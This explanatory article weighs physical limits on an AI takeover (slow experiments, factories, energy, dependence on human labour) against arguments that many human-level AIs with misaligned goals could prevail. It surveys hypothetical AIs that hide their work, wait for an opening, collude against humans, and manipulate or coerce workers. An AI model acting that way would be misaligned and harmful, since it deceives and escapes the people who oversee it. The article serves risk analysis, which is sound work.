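# Physical Limits on AI Takeover and the Reply from Misaligned Goals

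## The two arguments and what each one claims

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will. Philosophers, journalists and the people who run AI companies disagree about how likely one is, and much of their disagreement is about whether developers can build very capable systems that reliably do what people want. A narrower dispute is about power. Some sceptics grant that AI may come to outdo people at nearly every kind of intellectual work but deny that it could take over the world, because that would require getting things done in laboratories, factories and power stations, where intelligence helps only up to a point. A common reply is that AI systems with ordinary human skills would be enough, provided that they were very numerous, had goals that conflicted with humanity's and were willing to wait.

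The journalist Timothy B. Lee made the sceptical case in 2025 in *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a book review for his newsletter, Understanding AI. He was reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone on Earth no matter who built it. Lee breaks their case into three steps: humans are on a path to develop AI with superhuman intelligence, such AI will gain a lot of power over the physical world, and nobody knows how to ensure that it uses this power for good.

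Lee says that people outside the AI industry mostly doubt that superhuman AI is coming any time soon, and he thinks they are too complacent. Many people inside the industry accept that it is coming and will be powerful, and they argue about its goals. Of the claims about timing, power and goals, Lee thinks the weakest is that such an AI would have great power over the physical world. He argues that living things, wars and elections are too complex to predict by thought alone, so even a superintelligence would have to run slow experiments. A rogue AI would also start out far poorer than the governments and companies it meant to displace. He points out that Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and Alan Turing did a great deal to help the Allies win the Second World War, but none of them gained significant political power, because only governments could enrich the uranium and intercept the messages. Finally,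 Lee expects rival labs to match the first superhuman AI within a few months, so it would face humans advised by the second-best AI.

The wartime example supports Lee's argument less than it seems to. Fermi and Turing were not trying to seize power, and there were only a handful of people like them. Their careers show that cleverness alone does not bring power, but Lee needs to show more than that.

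Jakub Kraus, who reviewed the same book for the national security site Lawfare, makes a similar distinction but reaches a milder verdict. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) asks how hard it is to give an AI good goals and, separately, whether an AI with bad goals would succeed. He writes that intelligence "is not the same as power". He thinks the book leaves both questions open, but that it is far too early for sceptics to declare victory.

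The reply is older than either review. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky published *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* on his blog, Cold Takes. He recaps the usual story, in which a vastly intelligent AI hacks the world's software, manipulates people and invents overwhelming weapons, but argues that the danger does not depend on it. AIs with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber humans and hold more resources than they do. He compares them to a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who set out to bring down civilization using only the Internet. By "defeat" he means that humans "could all be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained".

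In his 2022 essay, Karnofsky argues that AIs could defeat humanity if they tried, and he sets aside the question of why they would try. He asks readers to suppose that, "for some weird reason", people keep designing AIs that coordinate to overthrow humanity. He gives his reasons for expecting such goals in a separate essay, Cold Takes' *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, where he argues that today's methods of building AI would probably lead to disaster by default if they produced powerful enough systems and nobody took specific countermeasures. He finds the conditional claim alarming on its own, since very few things could end civilization even if they "tried", and he would put the burden of proof on whoever calls such a thing safe. That is a reasonable attitude to risk, but it gives no evidence about what AIs would do.

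### Takeover, extinction and the terms of the dispute

Takeover and extinction are different outcomes, but writers on both sides treat them as the same. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) defines takeover narrowly, as AI systems actively seizing power and disempowering humanity in doing so. This excludes a small group of humans using AI to seize power, and it excludes AI making the world too complicated for people to steer. Bales distinguishes three losses that people might suffer. Under domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power over people and can make them act as they otherwise would not. Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a decent life, with food, shelter and friends. Disenfranchisement is the loss of a say in how civilization develops.

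Extinction would normally bring disenfranchisement, but people could also lose control without going extinct. Bales notes, however, that extinction would become more likely once decisions were no longer made by beings who care whether humans survive. He also concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require extremely strong AI, and that the case for expecting AI that strong is speculative.

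The distinction matters for Lee's review, which attacks the claim that an AI could become powerful enough to kill everyone. Refuting that claim would still leave open a takeover that most people survive. Destruction without control is also possible. Kaj Sotala, a researcher who has written on how AI catastrophes might unfold, points out that great damage does not take superhuman ability, since whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war with human intelligence (Sotala (2018), *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*). But starting that war would not give that person control of the world.

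The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term *decisive strategic advantage* in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to mean a lead, in technology or anything else, large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* explains that what counts as such a lead depends on the period, since a technology that would have let its holder conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little now. It adds that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, because a ruler may also have to withstand later attacks.

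The two sides have different kinds of AI in mind. *Superintelligence* is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, and this is what Yudkowsky and Soares fear and what Lee argues about. *Human-level AI* has no body and can do only what a skilled person working remotely at a computer can do. The term describes the skill of a single system but doesn't specify its speed or how many copies are running, which causes some confusion. A reader commenting on an earlier essay at Understanding AI observed that language models seem to work hundreds of times faster than people and never tire, so one stuck at human level would still look like a "super-genius". Sotala describes a case in between, an AI that excels only at the skills a takeover requires (he suggests manipulating people, cyberwarfare and biological warfare). Showing that superintelligence is a long way off would not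 show that this kind of AI is too.

The last distinction is between ability and motive. The *ability premise* is the claim that AI systems could overpower humanity if they tried. The *motive premise* is the claim that they would try, usually because they have *misaligned goals*, meaning goals that conflict with what their developers and users want. The research group AI Impacts separates the two claims in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, its summary of the case for existential risk. *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* also separates them. Its four premises are that developers could build AI capable of disempowering humanity by 2100, that they will build it if they can, that some of it will be misaligned, and that disempowering humanity would serve a wide range of misaligned goals. The first of these includes the ability premise, and the support for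 it comes from the pace of AI progress and the level that current systems have already reached. A sceptic like Lee can accept all of that evidence and still reject the ability premise, because he doubts that intellectual skill turns into physical power.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, accepts the ability premise. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", 50 million strong, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He gives this country a fairly good shot at taking over the world if it chose to, and he calls "if it chose to" the key question. He does not think that training inevitably produces AIs that seek power, though he counts misalignment as a real risk. His view does not support Karnofsky's claim, however, because geniuses who think ten to a hundred times faster than people are well above human level.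 Lee, by contrast, agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that developers cannot make AI models predictably follow instructions, but he denies that this would let the models take over the world.

### The arguments step by step

Lee does not number his premises. He is mainly concerned with experiments, but the same reasoning extends to energy and construction. One reader of his review asked whether a superintelligent AI could manage with existing energy supplies or would have to spend a decade fighting the planning system for another 100 gigawatts. With that worry included, the argument from physical limits is as follows.

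- L1. An AI that set out to overpower humanity would need physical means that it does not have at the start, such as weapons, machines, laboratories and energy, or control over other people's.
- L2. Getting those means involves physical bottlenecks, which are steps such as testing, building and supplying parts and power that limit progress however much thinking is available.
- L3. Governments, armies and companies hold the necessary resources now and will not give them up.
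- L4. While the AI works through these steps, people will notice and resist, with help from other AI systems of similar ability.
- Conclusion: even a superintelligence that tried to take over the world would fail.

People usually mean L2 when they talk about physical limits, but a delay protects humanity only if somebody uses it, so the argument also needs L4. That premise is in tension with Lee's concession about goals. If developers cannot reliably make an AI do what they want, it is unclear why the second-best AI would take humanity's side. Lee answers that people can already change a model's behaviour by prompting it or training it further, and he expects it will be possible to make copies of future models with different goals. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree. As Kraus reports their position, nobody would know how to steer any of these systems well enough, and the systems might collude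 with one another and exclude humans. Kraus thinks alignment may turn out easier than they suppose, and that it would not have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion. Either way, L4 depends on what goals the AIs have, which physical limits on factories do not determine.

Karnofsky's reply comes to five premises.

- R1. Developers will build human-level AI.
- R2. Its owners will be able to run a vast number of copies, meaning instances of one model that work at the same time (several hundred million at the outset, on Karnofsky's estimate), and the number will grow.
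- R3. These AIs will have goals that conflict with humanity's, and they will coordinate with each other.
- R4. They will mostly behave themselves until they see a good opening, and in the meantime they will gain money, servers, human allies and control over machines.
- R5. A population with human skills, about as large as humanity or larger and with resources to match, could overpower humanity.
- Conclusion: AI systems could take over the world without superintelligence.

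R3 contains the motive premise, which Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument. The rest of the argument supports the ability premise. Hostile goals don't make an AI stronger, and a single human-level AI that hated humanity would be about as dangerous as a malicious person with a good internet connection. The ability premise therefore depends on the number of AIs in R2 and the resources in R4.

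R3 also assumes that AIs will coordinate, which directly contradicts L4. Karnofsky considers the objection that many companies and governments will own AIs, so a balance of power will keep any one of them in check. He replies that this balance will not protect humans if AIs from different companies join forces, because the outcome then depends on the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans. On this assumption, the AIs that Lee expects to defend humanity would already be working against it.

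### How much the sceptic claims

"A takeover would fail" can mean three things, and they differ a good deal in how much evidence they need.

The weakest claim is that no takeover will follow within months of the first superintelligence. Lee argues mainly against this kind of quick takeover. He reports that Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to transform control over the physical world in months rather than decades, with a "best wild guess" of under a week for cracking the secrets of DNA. If even a few unavoidable steps took a year each, L2 could rule out a timetable like that with little help from the other premises.

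A sceptic might instead claim that there will be no takeover for decades. To support this claim, the sceptic has to say how long physical bottlenecks would last when AI does the design work and directs the labour, not just that they exist. If a bottleneck held for three years, L2 would be true but the claim would be false.

The strongest claim is that AI will never take over, and physical limits do little to support it. Humans built factories, power grids and armies through the same slow steps, so the steps do not rule out a takeover. Lee does believe in one permanent limit, that no one will ever fully understand or control the most complex systems, including living organisms. But human conquerors never fully understood the societies they conquered. The claim therefore has to rest on L3 and L4, on people keeping control of their resources and their AI allies indefinitely.

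One of Lee's commenters at Understanding AI pressed him on this ambiguity, writing that acting on the physical world is obviously slower than running software, but that Lee had offered no particular evidence that an AI could not act on the world any faster than humans do. Lee's stated view falls between these two claims. He says AI has "limited room" to speed up building and testing, and whether his argument is about months or decades depends on how much room that is.

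Karnofsky writes that it is hard to say how quickly the AIs in his scenario could develop new technologies or make money, and they spend much of the scenario waiting. Someone who claims only that there will be no quick takeover can therefore accept every premise from R1 to R5. The two arguments first conflict over the claim about decades, and that disagreement depends on how fast the AIs in R4 could build up physical resources.

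## Whether thinking can replace experiments

An AI that wanted weapons, factories or medicines of its own design would have to know which designs work. It could learn some of that from published work, but it would have to learn the rest by experiment, which is the physical bottleneck Lee writes about most. If experiments are slow and nothing can replace them, an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a person would still spend nearly all its time waiting.

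### Systems too complex to predict

Lee bases his argument on one made by his opponents, Yudkowsky and Soares. They say that engineers grow AI models rather than craft them. A training program adjusts the numbers inside a model little by little until its output is good, and nobody needs to understand what has formed inside. They compare this with evolution. Peacocks have long, cumbersome tails because early peahens happened to prefer them, and if evolution ran again from similar conditions, the result would be wildly different. They write that nobody can foresee the details, "no matter how clever you are".

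In his Understanding AI review, Lee accepts all of this and points out that living things are grown too. He sees a contradiction, because Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a superintelligence to design new life forms more or less at will. They describe trees as self-replicating factories and think any mind that understood biochemistry deeply enough could build such factories for its own purposes.

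This is less of a contradiction than Lee suggests. Predicting what a blind process will produce is harder than making something that works, because a designer can choose designs that behave predictably. Nobody could have foreseen the peacock, but biologists now edit genes and often get the change they wanted. Yudkowsky and Soares can also reply that grown systems baffle people but might not baffle a better mind. Lee thinks they will baffle every mind, which he does not prove, but his argument works as long as even an excellent designer is wrong often enough that somebody has to check.

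The technology writer Kevin Kelly had already coined the word "thinkism" for the view Lee attacks, that only a shortage of thinking holds progress back. He uses it in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, where he argues that no AI could think over every past nuclear experiment and come up with working fusion in a day. The data needed to settle the open questions do not exist yet, and thinking will not produce them.

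Wars and elections raise a slightly different problem, which is that small unknowns grow. In a chaotic system, an error of size ε in measuring the starting conditions grows to about ε·e^(λt) after a time t, where λ is a constant of the system. A forecast becomes useless once the error passes some tolerance Δ, which happens at

t = ln(Δ/ε) / λ

Each tenfold improvement in measurement precision adds the same amount of time to the forecast. If errors grow tenfold every five days, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only fifteen days. More intelligence does not change λ, the rate at which errors grow.

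This limits forecasting more than it limits control. A pilot can't predict gusts an hour ahead but can still land the plane by correcting for them as they come. An AI running a campaign or a war could adjust in the same way. It would have to wait for events, as its opponents would, but would not need to run experiments beforehand. Lee's argument is strongest where a design has to work before anyone can use it, as with a new organism or machine.

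### What extra intelligence is worth

*Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei's October 2024 essay on the good that AI might do, gives the most careful account of these limits. It uses the economic idea of marginal returns, the extra output from a little more of one input. For example, more pilots do little for an air force that has run out of planes. Amodei names five things that limit progress when intelligence is plentiful.

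- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and in many projects each experiment has to build on the last.
- Data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few results from accelerators to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity, of which chaotic systems are the clearest case.
- Constraints from humans, such as laws, the rules for clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits.
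- Physical laws, which limit how fast signals travel and how densely computers can compute.

These limits would apply differently to a hostile AI. Amodei writes that an AI with good goals would not want to break laws or harm people, and he sets other AIs aside. Much of the time spent developing a drug goes to showing that a barely effective treatment does more good than harm. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two might have been enough. An AI that did not care about patients could skip most of this testing. But it would have to hide its work, and someone might notice any delivery, rented laboratory or failed test.

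Amodei also thinks that other inputs limit intelligence heavily at first, but that intelligence later finds ways around many of them, for instance by inventing a method for learning from cells in a dish what used to require live animals. He guesses that AI could speed up biological discovery at least tenfold, giving 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in that time, but "very skeptical" of 100 years in a single year. More laboratories can run more projects at once, but within each project some experiments must be done in sequence, and each experiment takes a minimum amount of time.

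Amodei's evidence for the tenfold figure comes from the history of biology. A small number of researchers, often the same people repeatedly, make the most important discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or money. Biologists knew of CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. These are good examples of discoveries delayed by the lack of an idea, but they do not establish how common such discoveries are, because Amodei does not count those delayed by the lack of an instrument such as a microscope.

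In a LessWrong discussion of Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, one reader asked how anyone could be confident that most of these bottlenecks couldn't be sped up or avoided. That is a fair question for Lee, who thinks some limits are permanent, but Amodei claims only a delay. A delay of years does not reassure him. His later essay on AI's dangers uses the same definition of powerful AI and says that AI at this level raises concerns for civilization. If he is right about the pace, an AI could not crack biology in a week, but the need for experiments would not hold it back for many decades either.

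### The arithmetic of a partial speed-up

Suppose that a share p of the time a job takes goes on work that can be accelerated, and that this part becomes s times as fast. The remaining share, 1 − p, takes as long as before. The new time, as a fraction of the old, is (1 − p) + p/s, so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. Economists use a more general formula, in which a plentiful input can partly make up for a scarce one.

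Yudkowsky and Soares accept the point and illustrate it with a shopping trip in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an answer to readers on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*. The trip takes three hours, two of them spent riding to the shop and back on a horse. A car makes the travel ten times faster, so p is 2/3 and s is 10. The two hours of travel shrink to 12 minutes and the hour in the shop stays the same, so the trip takes 72 minutes instead of 180, a speed-up of 2.5. Even if travel took no time, the trip would still take an hour, so the speed-up could never exceed 3.

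By the same calculation, Amodei's guess of a tenfold speedup implies that the part of a project that thinking can't accelerate takes up at most a tenth of the project's present length, even if the thinking is instantaneous. Fitting a hundred years of work into one would require that part to be at most a hundredth. If a third of the time in a field goes on waiting for cells to grow, faster thinking alone could speed up the work by a factor of at most 3.

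The formula treats the hour in the shop as fixed, but a shopper who planned the route and bought fewer things could shorten that too. If the hour fell to half an hour, the trip would take 42 minutes and the speed-up would be about 4.3. Yudkowsky and Soares make essentially this argument in their reply. They agree that a civilization thinking a thousand times faster than humanity would not necessarily invent things a thousand times faster, but they deny that the waiting time is fixed, because a good enough mind would also work on shortening it.

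### Ways of needing fewer or faster tests

The time a project spends on experiments is roughly the number of rounds that must happen in sequence times the length of each round. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest ways an AI could reduce both. It could cut the number of rounds by finding the answer in old data, running simulations, or building something that works whichever theory is true. It could get more from each round by finding a quicker test, running many rough tests in parallel, combining several tests and separating the results afterwards, or building better apparatus.

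Their main example of old data being enough is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. They say eight years passed before anyone tested it on new data, when Frank Dyson and Arthur Eddington arranged for photographs of stars near the eclipsed sun in 1919 and measured how far the sun had bent their light. They argue that careful thinkers didn't need to wait. Astronomers already knew that Mercury's orbit drifts in a way that Newton's theory gets wrong, and Einstein's theory got it right. Einstein finished the theory in 1915, so the eight years seem to run from 1911, when he published an earlier calculation that gave only half the correct bending. He corrected it by theory before anyone had measured the effect, which if anything helps their case.

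Einstein's theory of gravity is a good example of how much a brilliant mind can get from little data, but it is also close to the most favourable example there is. The solar system has a few large bodies, one force that matters and centuries of accurate records. A cell has thousands of kinds of molecule acting on each other at once, and Amodei, who has worked as a biologist, says that clean measurements of any one effect are always scarce. Einstein also only had to find out what was true, without having to make anything.

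As an example of simulation replacing experiments, Yudkowsky and Soares cite AIs that learn to control robots, sometimes without using a real one. This works because engineers understand a robot's mechanics well enough to write a program that imitates it. A simulator is limited to what its makers know or can work out, which is not yet enough to imitate a whole living cell.

Yudkowsky and Soares use GPS satellites as an example of covering several theories at once. They say the builders gave the satellites two clocks, one that applied Einstein's correction and one that did not. This was easy because there were only two possibilities. Ten independent yes-or-no uncertainties produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, and it may be impossible to build a machine that works under all of them. Designers also cannot hedge against a problem they have not thought of.

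They also compare software with space probes. Programmers test constantly because testing is cheap, while the builders of a probe think hard, get it right and pack in instruments they can control from the ground. People do run fewer experiments when they are expensive. But probe builders work with physics they know very well, and they still spend years shaking, freezing and heating their hardware on the ground before launch.

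Yudkowsky and Soares use the Human Genome Project as their case for attacking the bottleneck directly. Planners expected it to take fifteen years and $3 billion. By Yudkowsky and Soares's figures, it took thirteen years and finished $300 million under budget, and the scientists mapped most of the genome in the last two years, with better methods and equipment. That is a speed-up of about 1.15 against the plan. The plan may already have allowed for better methods, so this probably understates what ingenuity achieved, and Amodei notes that the cost of reading genomes has fallen by several orders of magnitude over a couple of decades. Still, the project spent most of its first eleven years getting to the point where the work could go quickly. A faster mind might have thought of the better machines sooner, but someone would still have had to build and debug them.

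The same difficulty affects Yudkowsky and Soares's boldest suggestion, a bacterium that makes many different drugs on request or takes instructions by radio from a fast-thinking AI. Such a bacterium would shorten many later experiments, but the AI would first have to develop it by the slow methods, because the organism itself depends on the biotechnology whose speed is in dispute.

### Where calculation runs out

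The computational physicist who writes as titotal has tried to identify where calculation can no longer replace experiments, first for ordinary materials and later, in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), for machines built atom by atom.

The example from materials is the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have. It determines the colour of an LED, and transistors depend on it. Physicists know the equation that governs the band gap but cannot feasibly solve it exactly. For a salt crystal with 28 electrons, dividing space into only ten points in each direction gives each electron 1,000 possible positions. Describing all 28 together then takes 1,000²⁸, or 10⁸⁴, numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

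So physicists approximate. A quick method often gets the band gap wrong by a factor of two. A much better one is still off by about 7% for calcium oxide, 11% for zinc oxide and 8% for diamond, and its computing time rises steeply with the number of electrons. In Titotal's illustration, a supercomputer needs one minute for the quick method on 100 electrons and 100 minutes for the better one. At 1,000 electrons, the quick method takes about 16 hours and the better one about two years. At 10,000 electrons, the quick method takes about two years and the better one about 19,000 years. These figures are for a perfect crystal, but real silicon contains impurities that someone has to measure.

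These numbers describe particular methods, and nobody has ruled out better ones. The strongest evidence against titotal's pessimism is AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Amodei describes it as far more effective than decades of careful physical modelling. It learned from many thousands of protein structures that laboratories had already measured, rather than by solving the equations of quantum mechanics. It therefore shows that an AI can get far more out of existing data than people did, but also that it needed experiments to supply the data. An AI could also choose device designs that don't depend on numbers it can't calculate.

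Titotal then discusses a scenario that Yudkowsky had used for years, in which a superintelligence has proteins made to order, assembles them into tiny machines and uses those to build better ones out of diamond-like material. The theorists Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led a collaboration that began in the early 2000s and hoped to build factories of roughly this kind by 2030. It produced about a dozen peer-reviewed papers, almost all of which reported calculations. One paper described simulations of a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. A version with germanium at its tip failed four times out of five because the pair stayed stuck to the tool, and a version with silicon failed every time. In later simulations the germanium tool worked every time, which titotal found hard to believe.

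One experimental team, under Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, joined them but gave up on diamond after ten months. As far as titotal could find, only one group had ever imaged the atoms on the relevant diamond surface, and without an image nobody could tell whether the carbon had gone where it should. The team moved to silicon and built a tiny mechanical switch. The calculations about the best tool for diamond were of no use for building anything. At the present rate of research, titotal does not expect such factories for at least 60 years, if ever.

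Commenters objected that the post was about human researchers and hardly touched on superintelligence. One complained that it discussed AI risk only in a brief aside at the end, which relied on titotal's doubt that the kind of superintelligence Yudkowsky describes will ever exist. Another thought that a patient AI that could work undetected could wait out calculations lasting weeks or months, and a third pointed out that engineered bacteria might serve the same purpose without any diamond. Titotal replied that the post investigated one proposed method and had never claimed to debunk AI risk as a whole.

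The project was short of money and had only one team doing experiments, so it is a poor guide to what a million tireless researchers would do. But theorists had missed the obstacle that stopped it, and more theorists might have missed it too. If Yudkowsky's favourite illustration has problems, that should slightly lower confidence in the claim it illustrated, even though other routes remain.

### A trial with beginners at the bench

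AI models already outscore experts on written tests of biological knowledge. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether that knowledge helps people do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the Internet, and one could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together represented the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

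The main outcome, chosen in advance, was success in all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) achieved this, a difference well within chance (P = 0.759). The group with AI did better at four of the five separate tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, but it fell just short of statistical significance. Those with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier.

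Afterwards the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data therefore fit anything from a moderate hindrance to a large help. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The trial was also too small given how few succeeded. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the Internet group to finish, and at the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

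Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong in the cloning task. Of the participants who had AI, 40% never showed it a photograph of their work.

The trial has limited bearing on the dispute about takeover. It is good evidence that a model's score on a written test overstated how much it could help a beginner in 2025. It does not measure how well AI can make discoveries, since the participants were learning established techniques. An AI with money could also hire trained technicians, and the companies have since replaced all of the models used in the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

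### Laboratories that AI directs

An AI that chooses the experiments and has robots carry them out is closer to what Lee and his opponents are arguing about. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) explains why this is harder than mathematics. A computer can check a proposed solution to many mathematical problems with almost no computing, so an AI can generate huge numbers of candidates and keep the good ones. Biomedical tests are slow and expensive, and each result is only partly informative.

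AI already generates hypotheses faster than they are tested. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden built a system that forms hypotheses about yeast, plans experiments and sends instructions to laboratory robots, according to the university's *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026). The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn* reports that the system produced 1,933 hypotheses involving 16 amino acids, and that the researchers selected some, covering five of the amino acids, to test. People still did part of the physical work.

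Robots can run many experiments when each one is quick. Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف* describes PoLARIS, an American system that made lead-free nanomaterials brighter by running 120 experiments in 12 hours, each in a tiny droplet. Scientists had chosen the ingredients and the goal. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a review of the field, such laboratories usually search a range of recipes that people have already defined.

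The largest published run comes from OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues had GPT-5 design mixtures that use the contents of broken-up bacteria to make proteins outside living cells. Robots made the mixtures and measured how much protein each produced, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. The team tested 29,527 different mixtures in six rounds over six months. The best one made a standard test protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the best published recipe, and yielded 27% more protein per litre.

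Besides loading the machines, people changed the stock solutions between rounds so that the robots could measure them accurately, bought ingredients that GPT-5 had requested, improved the bacterial extract and switched to a different DNA template. Performance jumped in the fourth round, when the researchers also gave GPT-5 Internet access and a copy of the paper describing the previous record. It's hard to say how much of the gain was due to GPT-5, and since the comparison is with another team's recipe, nobody knows what human scientists would have achieved with the same robots. The cheapest mixture also yielded only a tenth as much protein in the robots' small wells as in ordinary test tubes, probably because of differences in oxygen supply, so moving the process to a different container required another experiment.

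Each mixture needed about 20 hours to react, so six consecutive rounds would need about five days of waiting if all the mixtures in a round ran at once. The project took six months. Most of the delay came from people, preparation and queues for machines, and only a small part from chemistry. If everything except the reaction time shrank to nothing, the same work could go about 36 times faster, but that would take far more equipment, and nobody has done it. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes autonomous laboratories as a way to remove the bottleneck of repeated experiments, though in this project they at most shortened it.

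In an October 2026 project, the AI also proposed what to investigate. According to IT之家's *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现*, which draws on a TechCrunch interview, Google's Gemini 4 Argon worked with the robotic laboratory of the drug-discovery company Molecule.one. The researchers gave it loose guidance, and within three days it had proposed a new reaction that removes a single nitrogen atom from a molecule and joins two common building blocks in one pot, along with a detailed plan.

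The first batch of 384 experiments almost entirely failed because nearly all of them used two starting materials that reacted badly with each other, which neither the AI nor the human chemists had foreseen. Running many tests at once helps when their errors are independent, but here hundreds of tests shared one mistake. It took an experiment to reveal the mistake, and human chemists had to work out what had gone wrong. One experiment that happened to avoid the bad combination had worked, and in the next round 37 of 96 attempts succeeded, then six of the last seven. The whole project still took only a month. For comparison, IT之家 mentions a 2023 system from Berkeley and Google DeepMind that made 36 of 57 new materials, but scientists had supplied the idea behind it.

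Even so, an AI that can run one kind of chemistry in a purpose-built laboratory is far from one that can run any laboratory. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), another review, concludes that results like these are evidence about particular set-ups and do not show that an AI can work unattended as a general scientist. It cites a 2025 study in which a model's ability to answer questions about a field did not reliably carry over into competence in the laboratory. The Molecule.one project began after the review came out, but it also depended on human chemists at its most difficult point.

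These two projects took roughly ten days to a month per round. At that rate, a development that needed 30 rounds in sequence would take between ten months and two and a half years, and one that needed 300 would take between eight and 25 years. On these figures, Lee's argument easily rules out a timetable of weeks. Whether it supports a delay of decades depends on how many rounds the weapons or robots would need and how much an AI could shorten each round. Epoch AI, a research group, has proposed a way to estimate such development times, but the number of rounds needed to develop the machines for a takeover is still guesswork.

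## How fast factories, energy and supply chains could grow

A design is useless until somebody builds it. An AI has more reason than a human plotter to care who does the building, because industry also keeps it running. AI models run on chips, which wear out and which very few factories can make. The chips need electricity, and people mine the fuel, mend the power lines and replace failed servers. If those people died or stopped coming to work, the AI would eventually stop running.

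### Doing without people

At the start of 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI-testing organisation METR, described in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, what it would take to escape this dependence. She calls AI *self-sufficient* when the AI systems, with their chips, power plants and robots, could go on making more copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. Besides maintaining the existing machines, the AIs would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, build new data centres and power stations, and find other materials as the old sources ran out. Cotra thinks today's systems obviously cannot do this.

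An AI that killed everyone before it could keep its servers running without people would defeat most purposes it could have. If it wanted to make something, learn something or stay in charge, it would fail once its servers stopped. This reasoning does not apply to an AI that can get what it wants without surviving, such as one that a training mistake had left caring only about ending human pollution. The servers would not stop immediately. Some dams can run for weeks or months with nobody on site, solar panels last for years, and warehouses hold a great many unused chips. An AI that already controlled capable robots in one well-supplied place might survive on these resources while it built more, but an AI without robots would eventually lose power.

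Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while still relying on people for important physical jobs. They might become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what they needed. Human rulers have long depended on farmers and labourers whom they did not consult. Such a takeover would be what Adam Bales calls domination, and it would not require robots. It would require a large, obedient workforce, however, and workers who could cut the power would have some leverage over the AI systems. The need for human labour is therefore a strong reason to doubt an early extinction, but a much weaker reason to doubt an early takeover.

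### When one input is scarce

The economists' formula that generalises Amdahl's law is

Y = (aL^r + (1 − a)K^r)^(1/r)

Y is output, L is labour, which here means thinking, and K is physical capital, such as machines, laboratories and power stations. The weight of labour is a, between 0 and 1, and r, which is at most 1, sets how easily one input can replace the other. At r = 1 the two are interchangeable. At r = 0 they replace each other less easily, but enough labour can still make up for any shortage of capital. When r is negative, a shortage of either input caps output, however much of the other is available.

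Take a = 0.5, r = −1 and K = 1. The formula becomes

Y = 1 / (0.5/L + 0.5) = 2L / (L + 1)

With one unit of thinking, output is 1. Ten units raise it to 1.82 and a thousand to 1.998, but no amount of thinking raises it to 2. This is Amdahl's law again, for a job in which half the time goes on work that can be sped up.

The ceiling depends heavily on r. For any negative r, it is K × (1 − a)^(1/r). With a = 0.5 and K = 1, the ceiling is 2 when r = −1 and 1,024 when r = −0.1.

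| r | Ceiling on output |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 4 |
| −0.4 | about 6 |
| −0.2 | 32 |
| −0.15 | about 100 |
| 0 | none |

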